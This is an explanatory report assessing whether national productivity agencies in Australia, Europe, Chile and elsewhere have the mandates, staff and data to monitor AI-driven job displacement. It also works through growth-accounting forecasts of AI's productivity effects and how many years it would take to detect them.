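# Can existing national productivity agencies monitor AI-driven automation for governments?

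## What is a national productivity agency, and what would it have to monitor?

A national productivity agency is a standing public body that studies productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from the labour and other resources it uses, and advises the government on how to raise it. Australia has had one, under various names, since 1973, but most of the others are much newer. New Zealand, Mexico and Chile created theirs between 2010 and 2015, and more European governments followed after the Council of the EU recommended in 2016 that every euro-area state have a National Productivity Board. Pilat (2023), in *The Rise of Pro-Productivity Institutions*, counted some 20 such commissions across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

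Governments now need to know how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over work that people do, and what happens to those people. They did not design national productivity agencies to answer these questions, but the agencies look like natural candidates. They study the whole economy, and according to the OECD's *Pro-productivity institutions at work*, much of their work already consists of gathering indicators and regularly reporting on them.

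### Why governments set them up

Most reforms that raise productivity hurt somebody. Abolishing a tariff on imported shoes, for example, costs a few shoe factories a lot and saves each household a little on every pair. The factories know what they stand to lose, and when, so they organise, while the households barely notice. Banks (2015), in *Institutions to promote pro-productivity policies*, puts this imbalance at the centre of the case for an independent agency. Banks, who chaired Australia's Productivity Commission from 1998 to 2012, adds that ministries for transport, farming or small business each deal mainly with one sector and can end up promoting that sector's interests. The finance ministry looks at the whole economy but is often busy with the budget.

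Elections also make reform harder, because the complaints tend to come before the next vote and the gains after it. Dougherty and Renda (2017), in *Pro-Productivity Institutions*, compared ten bodies and found that those outside government were freer to challenge vested interests and look past the electoral cycle.

The agency's remedy is to work out what a policy costs everyone and publish the answer. Australia's Tariff Board, founded in 1922, spent about four decades matching tariffs to what local industries needed to survive. In the 1970s the government turned the board into a commission with the opposite purpose, to counter industries lobbying for protection. The present Productivity Commission descends from that body.

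That rationale applies only partly to AI. In tariff disputes, those who stand to lose object loudly, and the agency argues for everyone else. Workers who lose out to AI may be hard to identify, especially when the loss is a job that a firm never advertises. A graduate who gets no interview has no lobby and may never learn why. An agency monitoring automation would have to actively search for the workers who lose out.

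### The main types

A standing inquiry body has its own staff and holds public inquiries, often on topics that ministers choose. Australia's Productivity Commission is the model. It takes written submissions, usually publishes a draft and holds hearings on it, then sends a final report to the Treasurer, who must release it.

An advisory council is a board of experts or interest groups, usually part-time, that relies on a ministry or institute for its secretariat. Most of the EU's National Productivity Boards take this form. Ireland's National Competitiveness and Productivity Council, for example, has up to sixteen members, with business strongly represented. It was founded in 1997 as a competitiveness council, and the government later added productivity to its remit.

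Some governments prefer a temporary task force. The Swedish government decided in April 2023 to appoint a Productivity Commission, which produced an interim report, *Goda möjligheter till ökat välstånd* (2024), and a final report, *Fler möjligheter till ökat välstånd* (2025). A body like this can give a government a thorough diagnosis, but it closes when it delivers its report, so it cannot monitor anything for long. It therefore falls outside the definition of a national productivity agency used here.

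Productivity centres serve businesses more than ministers. Several European countries set them up mostly to give firms technical advice, under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. Pilat notes that several such centres still operate in Asia, including the Japan Productivity Center.

An organisation's name is a poor guide to its ties to government. Britain has a Productivity Commission too, but two research institutes founded it in 2021, and it has only an indirect link to government.

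### What the agencies measure now

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Reserve Bank of Australia's explainer *Productivity* gives the example of a toy factory worker who makes 120 dolls in a 40-hour week, which is a labour productivity of three dolls an hour. For a whole country, economists divide gross domestic product by total hours worked.

Multifactor productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose the toy factory's output rises by 7% in a year while its combined input of labour and machinery rises by 5%. Dividing 107 by 105 gives a gain in multifactor productivity of about 1.9%. Labour productivity usually grows faster than multifactor productivity because, as the Productivity Commission's *What is productivity?* explains, workers also get more and better equipment over time, which raises their hourly output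 even if firms get no better at using it.

Both numbers tend to change slowly. Labour productivity across the OECD grew by 1.2% in 2024, close to its average pace in the 2010s, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026).

Neither number shows what happened to jobs. The toy factory's labour productivity doubles if it makes the same number of dolls in half the hours, but also if it keeps everyone on and makes twice as many dolls. An agency that wanted to monitor automation would therefore need to track more than these two numbers.

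### Diffusion, displacement and capability

Diffusion is the spread of AI use across firms, workers and tasks. It can be high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, every large bank in a country might pay for an AI system that few of its staff use, and those few might use it only to tidy their emails. The OECD points out that surveys within a single country can also yield different adoption rates because they define AI differently.

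Displacement is the loss of work because AI does tasks that people used to do. It includes layoffs, shorter hours and hiring that does not happen. Layoffs leave a trace in the records of firms and benefits offices, but a firm's decision not to fill a post may leave none.

Capability is what AI systems can do, and researchers can measure it whether or not the systems are in use. One indicator might be the share of a bookkeeper's usual tasks that a system completes correctly in a test. Because firms cannot hand over a task until a system can do it, capability indicators give the earliest notice of change. They are also the weakest evidence about jobs, because cost, law or habit may keep firms from using a capable system for years.

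Researchers often try to bridge that gap with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), a ministry rather than a productivity agency, relies on such scores in *AI and employment in Australia* (2026). On its scale from 0 to 1, occupations score from 0.10 to 0.81, with filing clerks and keyboard operators near the top and domestic cleaners and handypersons near the bottom.

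A high exposure score does not show that anyone in the occupation uses AI or has lost work to it. Software programmers, for example, are in the most exposed fifth of Australian occupations, but their number grew by 25% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and February 2026. The scores also become outdated. DEWR's scores describe potential exposure as of 2025, and the ranking of occupations will change if AI systems improve faster at some kinds of work than at others.

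### Why the effect on jobs has to be measured

Even a perfect measure of capability and diffusion would not be enough to determine the effect on employment. The standard explanation comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who in 2019 separated three effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect increases demand because automation lowers prices, so customers buy more or spend what they save on other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. The reinstatement effect also increases demand, because new technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage.

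A hypothetical translation bureau shows how these effects combine. It employs 100 translators for 40 hours a week, and each page takes one hour, so the bureau produces 4,000 pages a week. Then it buys an AI system that drafts every page, and a translator needs only half an hour to correct each draft. If nothing else changed, 50 translators could do the work of 100, which is the displacement effect.

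But the bureau can now charge less, so clients send it more pages. It also needs people for tasks that did not exist before, such as maintaining the glossary from which the system works and testing its drafts for kinds of error that no human translator makes. How many people it ends up employing depends on the size of these two responses:

| | Before AI | Clients respond weakly | Clients respond strongly |
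|---|---|---|---|
| Pages a week | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| Translators needed | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| People on new tasks | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Total jobs | 100 | 70 | 105 |
| Pages per hour worked | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The bureau uses the same technology in the same way in the last two columns, but it loses 30 jobs in one and gains five in the other. Labour productivity rises in both, and it rises more where jobs are lost. To predict which outcome will occur, someone would have to collect data on how strongly the bureau's clients respond to a lower price and how much new work appears.

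In a real economy, clients who save money on translation may spend it on restaurant meals, so some of the new jobs appear in another industry and perhaps another town. The 25 people doing new tasks may not include any of the translators who left. A net gain of five jobs can therefore coincide with a lot of displacement, which a monitor that tracked only total employment would miss.

The historical record is mixed too. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. For Australia, DEWR cites research by Jeff Borland and Michael Coelli, who concluded that the reinstatement and productivity effects had consistently made up for displacement. Neither history settles what AI will do, and informed guesses vary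 widely. Acemoglu expects AI to heavily affect only 5% of jobs over ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

### Three tasks inside "monitoring"

A minister who asks an agency to monitor all this could want quite different things. One is a description of what has happened. For example, DEWR reports that employment in the most exposed fifth of Australian occupations grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. If the surveys and exposure scores are sound, this is just a fact about the two groups.

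Showing that AI caused the gap requires an estimate of how employment would have developed without AI, which is less certain because many of the exposed jobs are clerical ones that were already in long decline. DEWR's statistical model follows 355 occupations from 2015 and compares their employment growth before and after ChatGPT's release. It estimates that employment in an occupation with AI exposure one standard deviation above average is about 2% below its earlier trend. The result was no longer statistically significant with either of two other sets of exposure scores. DEWR treats the finding as a reason to keep watching, which seems about right.

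The third task is to warn of what is coming. DEWR does not attempt this, and its framework contains no forecasts or measures of AI capability. That is defensible for a department that wants to stay close to its data, but a government that hopes to retrain workers or adjust its benefits system before jobs are lost would need earlier warning.

These tasks also conflict. Convincing attribution needs years of data, so a warning that waits for it may come too late to be useful. A warning issued without it may be false, and ministers will be less willing to listen to an agency that has raised false alarms. An agency could do one of these tasks well and be no help with another, so the following sections test the productivity agencies on description, attribution and warning separately.

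## What are these agencies required to do, and with what staff and data?

To describe, attribute or warn of AI's effects on work, an agency needs the legal freedom to study them, economists and data. Few national productivity agencies have all three. Belgium's has a legal right to the government's data but no full-time staff to analyse it. Australia's has 170 staff but can force a firm to hand over information only in certain kinds of inquiry.

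### The agencies side by side

The OECD stocktake, first published in 2022, is still the broadest survey of these bodies and lists sixteen. Pilat compared eleven in 2023. Parts of both are now out of date. New Zealand's government has closed its Productivity Commission. Chile's body is now the National Commission for Evaluation and Productivity (CNEP), and Pablo García became its president in August 2025, according to CNEP. France Stratégie, the public think tank that hosted the French board, merged with the government's planning commission in 2025.

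In the table, a year in brackets marks an older figure that may have changed.

| Country | Body | Type | Who sets its agenda | Reporting duty | Staff and budget | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Productivity Commission | Standing inquiry body | Treasurer for inquiries, itself for research | Inquiry reports, which go to parliament within 25 sitting days | 170 staff, A$38.5m (2026–27) | Wide access to government data; can compel evidence in some inquiries |
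| Chile | CNEP | Standing inquiry body | Autonomous; reports to two committees of ministers | Annual productivity report | Secretariat of 11 (2019) | Official statistics, plus data from business associations |
| Ireland | National Competitiveness and Productivity Council | Advisory council | Itself | Two reports a year | Secretariat from a ministry | Published data and consultation with business |
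| France | Conseil national de productivité | Advisory council | Itself | Annual report | 11 academic economists; secretariat from a public think tank (2022) | Through a network of government advisory bodies |
| Belgium | Conseil national de la productivité | Advisory council | Its three-member bureau | Annual report | No budget or full-time staff of its own (2022) | Legal right to government data |
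| Germany | Council of Economic Experts | Advisory council | Itself | Annual report | Own staff; more money for the added role | Legal guarantee |
| Netherlands | Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) | Research agency | Itself; may not take instructions | Annual report | Own staff, full-time director | Uses firm-level records |
| Denmark | Economic Councils | Advisory council | Four independent economists | Annual report | DKK 28.6m (2020) | Uses firm-level records |
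| Slovakia | Council for Competitiveness and Productivity | Advisory council | Board under the economy minister | Annual report | No budget or full-time staff of its own (2022) | Through the ministry |
| Hungary | National Competitiveness Council | Advisory council | Council under a political head | None | Finance ministry supplies the staff (2022) | Through the ministry and members' institutions |
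| United States | Council of Economic Advisers | Advisory council | Serves the President | Annual report | Three members and a small staff | Federal statistics |
| Japan | Japan Productivity Center | Productivity centre | Itself | None to government | Private foundation | Published statistics |

The OECD counts the US Council of Economic Advisers as a productivity institution, although it is a White House office whose chair the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Its annual report covers the whole economy and makes no direct recommendations on productivity. But Congress created the council through the Employment Act of 1946, so its mandate has included jobs from the start, unlike those of most European boards.

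The Japan Productivity Center, founded in 1955, provides services to firms and publishes a yearly comparison of Japan's labour productivity with that of other countries. Its first founding principle was that higher productivity should raise employment in the long run, and that government and business should work together to prevent unemployment in the meantime. Ministers now have similar concerns about AI, but the principle does not require the Center to report to them or entitle it to official records.

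### What the EU asks of its members

Many European boards resemble each other because of the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on the establishment of National Productivity Boards* (2016). The European Commission had proposed a more ambitious plan in October 2015, for "National Competitiveness Boards" that would help inform wage-setting in each country and whose work the Commission would coordinate. The Council dropped the wage-setting role and the Commission's coordination before adopting the text in September 2016, according to *National Productivity Boards* (García, Giamboni and Vigani, 2023).

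The final text invited every euro-area state to have one identifiable board by March 2018 and encouraged the other member states to do the same. The board should analyse developments and policies in productivity and competitiveness, work continuously, and publish its analyses and an annual report. It should also have functional autonomy from any public authority that designs or carries out policy in its field. In practice this means a ministry may fund the board and lend it staff, but may not direct its conclusions.

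This autonomy should include the choice of subject. According to the OECD, all the boards said they decided their own work programme when the European Commission surveyed them for a 2019 progress report. A board with that freedom can make AI the theme of its next report without seeking permission. Some boards have already covered AI. *EU productivity challenges* (Kutos, 2026), a presentation by a director in the Commission's economics department, lists the impact of AI on productivity among the topics of the boards' 2025 reports.

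A recommendation is not binding, however. The EU's fiscal councils, which check governments' budgets, rest on a directive and a regulation that require countries to give them adequate resources. García and colleagues note that the need for resources is only implied for productivity boards. Their paper, written by European Commission staff, also shows that countries have followed the recommendation unevenly. In June 2023, 19 EU states had a board. Seven of these boards worked under rules that did not explicitly grant functional autonomy, and eight had no guaranteed access to the information they needed.

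All the agencies except Hungary's had a mandate to publish an annual report, though some skipped years. Kutos lists sixteen countries whose latest report came out between December 2024 and early 2026. Croatia, Cyprus, Hungary and Portugal, which were among the 19, are not on the list.

Even boards that publish every year are slow to report on a technology that changes within months. Twelve of the 19 boards also published other work, which can help fill the gap. Ireland's council issues short bulletins, and the OECD found that these drew responses from ministries and attention from the media. The council could issue a regular bulletin on AI and jobs without a new legal basis, but it would need someone to write it.

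### What the mandates leave out

The most important omission from the boards' mandate is employment. The Council of the European Union asks them to consider innovation, investment and the ability to attract skilled people as drivers of productivity and competitiveness, but not to track who loses work. A board could probably justify covering displacement by arguing that it belongs in any account of how AI raises output per hour, but a board that preferred to avoid the subject could cite the same text as a reason to leave it out.

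Some national rules are narrower still. In December 2021 the Slovak government gave its new board a mandate to cover "in particular" the business environment, innovation, foreign trade, education and efficient public administration. That wording does not rule out work on jobs.

The 2018 act that created the Belgian board bars it from analysing wage-setting mechanisms, which the country leaves to unions and employers. This could matter if the translation bureau from the earlier example kept all 100 translators but paid them less because the AI system now does the harder half of each page. A count of layoffs would miss the change. The Belgian board could presumably report that translators' pay had fallen, since the exclusion covers how wages are set rather than what people earn. But the exclusion would prevent it from explaining how Belgium's system of collective bargaining had let AI push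 pay down.

Australia's Productivity Commission has the widest remit of any agency in the table, and that remit fits AI-driven automation well. The *Productivity Commission Act 1998* defines "industry" to cover any kind of business or activity. In all its work, the Commission must consider the need to increase employment, ease adjustment to structural change and avoid the hardship such change can cause. At least one commissioner must have extensive experience of the social effects of economic adjustment.

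The Commission has to keep these things in mind, but the Act does not require it to measure any of them. Its annual report must cover the inquiries that ministers have referred to it, certain complaints about government businesses, and the help and regulation that industries receive. The Commission "may also report on industry and productivity performance generally". The Act therefore makes even the Commission's regular monitoring of productivity optional.

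The Act also has a rule on modelling that would affect official estimates of AI's effect on jobs. When the Commission relies on formal economic modelling in a report requested by the minister, it must use at least two models where practicable and make their assumptions explicit. If using two is not practicable, it must appoint an independent panel to comment on the modelling. This is a sensible protection against a single bad model, but it takes time. The Commission's own research is exempt, so it could issue a quick warning more easily on its own initiative than at a minister's request.

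### Staff and money

The Australian Treasury's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026) put the Commission's average staffing at 170 for 2026–27 and its appropriation at A$38.5 million. That is large for an agency in this field, but most of its staff are already committed to existing work. In 2025–26 it expected to release 14 draft or final reports from inquiries and commissioned studies, against a target of more than six. It also produces a yearly report on government services and a review of trade and industry assistance. Staff costs are about 83% of planned spending. The supplier budget, which would presumably have to cover any data bought from private firms, falls from A$5.4 million in 2025–26 to A$1.4 million in 2029–30. The Commission also ran a voluntary redundancy programme in 2025–26 to reduce staffing and later spending.

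The Commission's standing duty to monitor Closing the Gap is a useful precedent. Australian governments have agreed targets for closing the gap between Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and other Australians, and the Commission tracks progress towards them on a public dashboard and in a yearly data report. It therefore has experience of continuous, public monitoring for governments that may not like the results. But governments had settled what to measure before the Commission began that work, and somebody would first have to choose the indicators for AI.

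In Europe the numbers are much smaller. The OECD found that the Belgian and Slovak boards had no budget or staff of their own. In Belgium the federal economics ministry supplies the secretariat, and the twelve board members, half federal and half regional, come from the central bank, universities and other institutions. Members of the EU boards are mostly part-time and unsalaried, except in Denmark and a few other countries. García and colleagues add that boards with a separate secretariat have, on average, clearly more members than support staff. Board members can agree on what AI may be doing to the labour market, but monitoring it also requires staff to clean payroll data.

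Denmark's Economic Councils received DKK 28.6 million (about €3.8 million) in 2020 for all their work on the economy, the environment and productivity. When the German government made its Council of Economic Experts the productivity board, it raised the council's funding accordingly. Austria gives its board a separate line in the national budget and a secretariat independent of government. Latvia has financed its board project by project, which the OECD considers a threat to continuous work. An AI monitor funded this way might start tracking a set of indicators and then have to stop between grants.

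More recent assessments describe the same weaknesses. García, Leodolter and Turrini (2024), in *National Productivity Boards after Seven Years*, concluded that the boards would especially benefit from stronger guarantees of independence and adequate resources. Thomas and Reinstaller (2026), in *Recharging Europe's competitiveness*, list unstable funding and weak access to data among the boards' problems. Thomas and Reinstaller have an interest in this diagnosis, since they work in the office of the Austrian board and want a European board alongside the national ones. But Commission staff reached much the same diagnosis.

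### What data they can get

Most of these agencies produce no data. They use figures from statistical offices, central banks and other public bodies, and from databases maintained by the OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. This is reasonable for a body with three economists, but it means an agency cannot monitor what its sources do not measure. For example, if the national statistical office does not ask firms whether they left a post empty because of AI, the productivity board will not have that information.

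Chile's agency, CNEP, does more than most by computing its own estimate of multifactor productivity each year, using figures from the statistics institute and the central bank. CNEP's *Informe Anual de Productividad 2024* (2025) put growth in 2024 between −0.2% and 0.1%, in line with sixteen years of stagnation. CNEP calculates the figure both with and without mining, because copper is so important in Chile that a change at the mines can move the national figure even when nothing changes elsewhere.

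This exercise has two features that an AI monitor could use. It is quick for work of this kind, with the 2024 estimate published in January 2025. It also separates the number of workers, which grew by 2.9%, from their average hours, which fell by 1.6%. A simple headcount would miss the fall in hours, but the calculation does not show why it happened.

Several other boards have used firm-level microdata to compare the most productive firms in an industry, the "frontier", with the rest, the "laggards". If new technology spreads slowly, the gap between them should widen. García and colleagues report that it widened in France between 1991 and 2016, while the Dutch agency found no sign that frontier firms were pulling away. The gap is an indirect measure of diffusion and could show whether AI is helping only a few firms.

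The records arrive late, which seriously limits their use as an early warning. The French board's 2022 report used data ending in 2016, and Denmark's 2022 report on the movement of activity between firms used data ending in 2018. With the same delays, a report published in 2026 would use data ending between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

The French board has also built something close to a warning tool, an econometric model that identifies which characteristics of a firm predict failure. A similar model for jobs would be valuable but harder to build. The business failure model can be estimated from thousands of past bankruptcies, whereas the jobs that AI has already displaced are few, recent and hard to identify.

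Agencies' legal access to data varies as much as their staffing does. Belgium's law gives its board permanent and continuous access to relevant data from government institutions. Germany, Luxembourg and Austria also guarantee their boards timely information by law. Access does not seem to depend on being part of the government. The OECD points out that Australia's Productivity Commission operates at arm's length from ministers and still has a high level of access to government data.

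Only Australia's agency clearly has the power to demand evidence from outside government. Under the Act, its chair can require a person to supply a signed statement or documents, but only when the Commission is required to hold hearings for an inquiry or is investigating a complaint that a government business has an unfair advantage over private competitors. The chair must give at least 14 days' notice, and the maximum penalty for refusing is six months in prison.

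If the Treasurer ordered an inquiry into AI and employment, with hearings, the Commission could ask a bank how many graduate posts it had left unfilled since buying an AI system, and the bank could not simply ignore the request. Official statistics lack this information. But the Commission's power to demand an answer lasts only as long as the inquiry, so it could not require one every quarter. It could measure displacement well once, but for a regular series it would have to rely on voluntary answers or other agencies' records.

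### Large economies without an official agency

Britain has no government productivity agency. Its Productivity Commission relies on the two research institutes that founded it. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research provides the secretariat, and The Productivity Institute provides the money. The Commission can publish what it likes, but ministers cannot instruct it to monitor anything, and it has no statutory right to see tax or benefits records.

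When García and colleagues counted in 2023, Italy, Spain and Poland were the largest EU economies without a productivity board or a plan for one. Spain has since set up a productivity council, and Italy's National Council for Economics and Labour, an older advisory body, now publishes a productivity report. Bulgaria, Czechia and Estonia also had no board in 2023. Sweden has had only its temporary commission. Romania wound down its board in 2020, according to the European Commission (2021).

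Canada, Japan and South Korea appear in neither the OECD table nor Pilat's comparison. Both cover only a selection of countries, so the omission merely suggests that these three lack a public productivity agency. Japan has a well-known productivity organisation but no public agency that answers to ministers on productivity.

### Who could start under present law

Neither the Australian Act nor the EU Recommendation mentions AI, but an agency that may choose its own subjects within productivity can study a technology that changes output per hour. For most of these agencies, it is less clear what they could do with their current staff and data.

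The agencies in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark could start publishing regular descriptions of AI's spread and of employment in exposed occupations without any change in the law. They employ economists and control at least part of their own agendas. Dutch law also forbids the CPB to seek or accept instructions. All four could also try to work out which changes AI caused, and the Dutch and Danish agencies have considerable experience of economic modelling. Australia's Commission, though, would depend on the Treasurer to order hearings if it wanted new evidence from firms.

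France, Ireland, Belgium and Chile have the legal authority to monitor AI-driven automation but lack the staff. Belgium is the clearest case, since its board has access to government records, which many other boards struggle to get, but nobody to analyse them full time. A few economists on secondment could help considerably. Chile's CNEP had a secretariat of eleven, including two lawyers and a communications expert, and a quarterly AI series would compete with its other work for staff time. Ireland's council could ask its business members directly how they use AI, which would be cheap and quick, but the answers would need checking against other evidence because firms may be reluctant to describe the jobs they have stopped filling.

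In Slovakia and Hungary, monitoring would depend on the minister. Ten of the Slovak board's 23 members are government officials, the economy minister chairs it, and the economy ministry serves as its secretariat. The board is free to study AI and jobs if the minister wants that. Hungary's council does not even have to publish an annual report.

The American council could also do the work under its present mandate, and it is closer to the person who would act on a warning than any other body in the table. But its members often leave within two years to return to their universities, so it is poorly suited to maintaining an indicator that has to stay consistent for a decade.

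Unusually, the 1963 law governing Germany's Council of Economic Experts requires an additional report when the council sees developments that endanger certain economic goals, including high employment. If the council found that AI was beginning to displace workers on a large scale, it would be legally required to say so before its next annual report. A board required only to report annually could legally wait months to disclose the same finding.

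## Would automation by AI show up in productivity statistics?

Automation by AI should show up in productivity statistics as higher output per hour, if it lets people produce more in less time. But gains as small as many economists forecast would take years or decades to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. Ministers could not determine from even a large gain how many people had lost work.

### Growth accounting

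Agencies analyse productivity mainly through growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour into multifactor productivity growth and the contribution of extra equipment:

labour productivity growth = multifactor productivity growth + (capital share × growth in capital per hour)

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of buildings, machines and software rather than to workers. It is the weight because, in competitive markets, each input earns roughly what it adds to output. Economists call the term in brackets capital deepening.

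If a country's output grows by 2.5% in a year, its hours worked by 1% and its capital stock by 3%, output per hour rises by about 1.5% and capital per hour by about 2%. With a capital share of 0.47, roughly Australia's, capital deepening accounts for 0.94 percentage points (0.47 × 2) of the growth in output per hour. The remaining 0.56 points are multifactor productivity growth.

Multifactor productivity is a remainder, so any error in the other figures also changes it. Suppose hours in this country really grew by 0.5% instead of 1%. Output per hour then rose by 2%, capital deepening contributed 1.18 points, and multifactor productivity grew by 0.82%. The half-point error in hours changes multifactor productivity growth by about a quarter of a point, which is more than Australia's official estimate of the yearly gain from AI.

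### How Australia reached its estimate

That estimate comes from the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of an inquiry that the Treasurer ordered. The Commission thinks AI will likely raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over ten years, which it converts into a labour productivity gain of about 4.3%.

The Commission started from a much lower forecast by Acemoglu, whose work with Restrepo separated the effects of automation on jobs. Both forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of activity a technology affects multiplied by the efficiency gain in that share. For example, if AI made a tenth of the economy 20% more efficient, the whole economy would gain about 2%.

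| Input | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Efficiency gain in affected activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% comes from research on computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. It is the share of suitable tasks that a firm could profitably automate at 2022 computing prices if it had to build its own system. The share was 88% if one system could serve the whole United States. The Commission assumed that half of adoption would involve systems built for one firm and half would involve ready-made products. It assumed that 50% of tasks would be profitable to automate with the first kind, as computing gets cheaper, and 90% with the second, for an average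 of 70%.

The Commission supports the higher figure by comparing the cost of a premium chatbot subscription, about A$40 a month, with the value of a 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity, about A$150 a month. The subscription therefore pays for itself if it makes the worker about 0.3% more productive.

Both forecasts base the efficiency gain on experiments in which AI cut the labour needed for a task. The experiments found savings of 27%, which Acemoglu reduced to 21.5% because some tasks are harder to speed up. He then multiplied this by labour's share of costs, assuming that AI saves workers' time but not equipment or office space. The Commission thought AI often saves both, since a programmer who finishes sooner also frees a laptop and a desk. It applied the full 21.5% to half the cases and multiplied by labour's share only in the other half, which gives an average of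 16.4%.

Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from adoption. Changing only Acemoglu's adoption figure, from 23% to 70%, would triple his result to 1.6%, while changing only the efficiency gain would raise it to about 0.75%. The Commission's forecast therefore depends largely on its adoption figure, which measures where AI would be profitable, not where firms will use it.

Capital deepening accounts for the increase from 2.3% to 4.3%. When firms become more efficient, investing in more equipment becomes worthwhile, and the usual assumption is that capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour. In growth accounting, the labour productivity gain then equals the multifactor gain divided by labour's share of income, or 2.3 ÷ 0.53. Nearly half of the 4.3% therefore depends on investment that firms have yet to make.

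The Commission values the gain at A$116 billion a year in extra GDP, assuming that population, employment and working hours stay at their current levels. That is a reasonable way to estimate the value of higher productivity, but because it assumes no net loss of work, the figure is not evidence that AI will not reduce employment.

### Other forecasts

The Commission's review of the research found estimates of multifactor productivity gains ranging from 0.5% to 13% over ten years. The highest estimates come from economists who compared AI with earlier technological revolutions instead of adding up its effects on individual tasks.

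*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), by OECD economists, uses a task-based method similar to the Commission's. It estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, depending on the country and the speed of adoption. The range is 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States and Britain, which have large finance and professional services industries, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan. Australia's 4.3% works out at about 0.43 points a year, near the bottom of the American and British range. For comparison, information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the 1990s boom.

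The comparison is similar for multifactor productivity. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review that draws on the OECD's work, puts the gain at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.23 in Australia.

Filippucci and colleagues reached their higher numbers despite using lower adoption rates than the Commission, because they assumed larger gains per task, averaging 30%, and treated more tasks as open to AI. After looking at how electricity, computers and mobile phones had spread, they projected that between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI in core parts of their business by 2034. They put the share of tasks exposed to AI at 50% to 80% in finance and other knowledge-intensive services, and at 10% to 30% in mining, farming and construction. This difference between industries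 matters for Australia because mining is a large industry there and the Commission used an American estimate of exposure for the whole economy.

All these forecasts go out of date quickly because they depend on experiments with particular AI systems. The Commission acknowledges that most of its evidence on tasks comes from earlier models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks and projects further gains as models grow. It multiplies a 19.9% share of tasks by a 175% productivity effect and a 57% labour share to get a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, nearly forty times Acemoglu's figure.

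That is probably too high for a ten-year forecast, because the calculation assumes that firms will use AI for every task it can do. With the Commission's 70% adoption figure, the result would be about 14%, and with Acemoglu's 23% it would be under 5%. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and a 175% gain is large. The calculation is still useful as an upper case for testing whether official statistics would show a very large effect.

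### How long the effect would take to show

A gain of 2.3% over ten years, spread evenly, is about 0.23 percentage points a year. Productivity growth also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and energy prices. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance of a year's growth from the average. Averaging over more years reduces the variation, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of years.

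By a common rule of thumb, an effect is distinguishable from chance when it is at least twice its standard error, the uncertainty that remains in the average. The number of years needed is then:

years = (2 × standard deviation ÷ yearly effect)²

With a standard deviation of 1 point and an effect of 0.23 points, this gives (2 ÷ 0.23)², or about 76 years.

A standard deviation of one point is a round number, and the real figure depends on the country and period. American labour productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. The standard deviation over these three years is only 0.53 points, but they include neither a recession nor the pandemic, when growth varied much more. Britain's figures are noisier. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, in *Q3 2026: A stronger picture of UK productivity*, report that year-on-year growth in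 output per hour fell from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the fourth. The five readings up to the third quarter of 2026 have a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

The table applies the formula to AI effects of different sizes, rounding up to whole years.

| Forecast | Points a year | Years needed if growth varies by 0.53 points | Years needed if growth varies by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
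| Productivity Commission, multifactor productivity | 0.23 | 22 | 76 |
| Productivity Commission, labour productivity | 0.43 | 7 | 22 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, fast adoption, top of range | 1.3 | 1 | 3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

The seven-year estimate is optimistic for two reasons. The formula assumes that the full yearly effect begins at once, but new technologies usually spread slowly at first. It also assumes that the agency knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, but the agency has to estimate that from earlier years, which are noisy too.

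If the agency used the ten years before AI as its baseline, it would have to wait 16 years instead of seven to detect the 0.43-point effect. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it could never detect the effect, because the uncertainty in the baseline alone would be too large.

An effect of 2 points a year would be visible almost immediately. The agency would know that something unusual was happening, but it would still have to show that AI was the cause. Productivity statistics could therefore alert a government to an economic upheaval but miss effects of the size the Commission considers likely.

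### Gains and losses in the wrong place

AI creates several kinds of measurement error that do not average out, so more years of data would not correct them.

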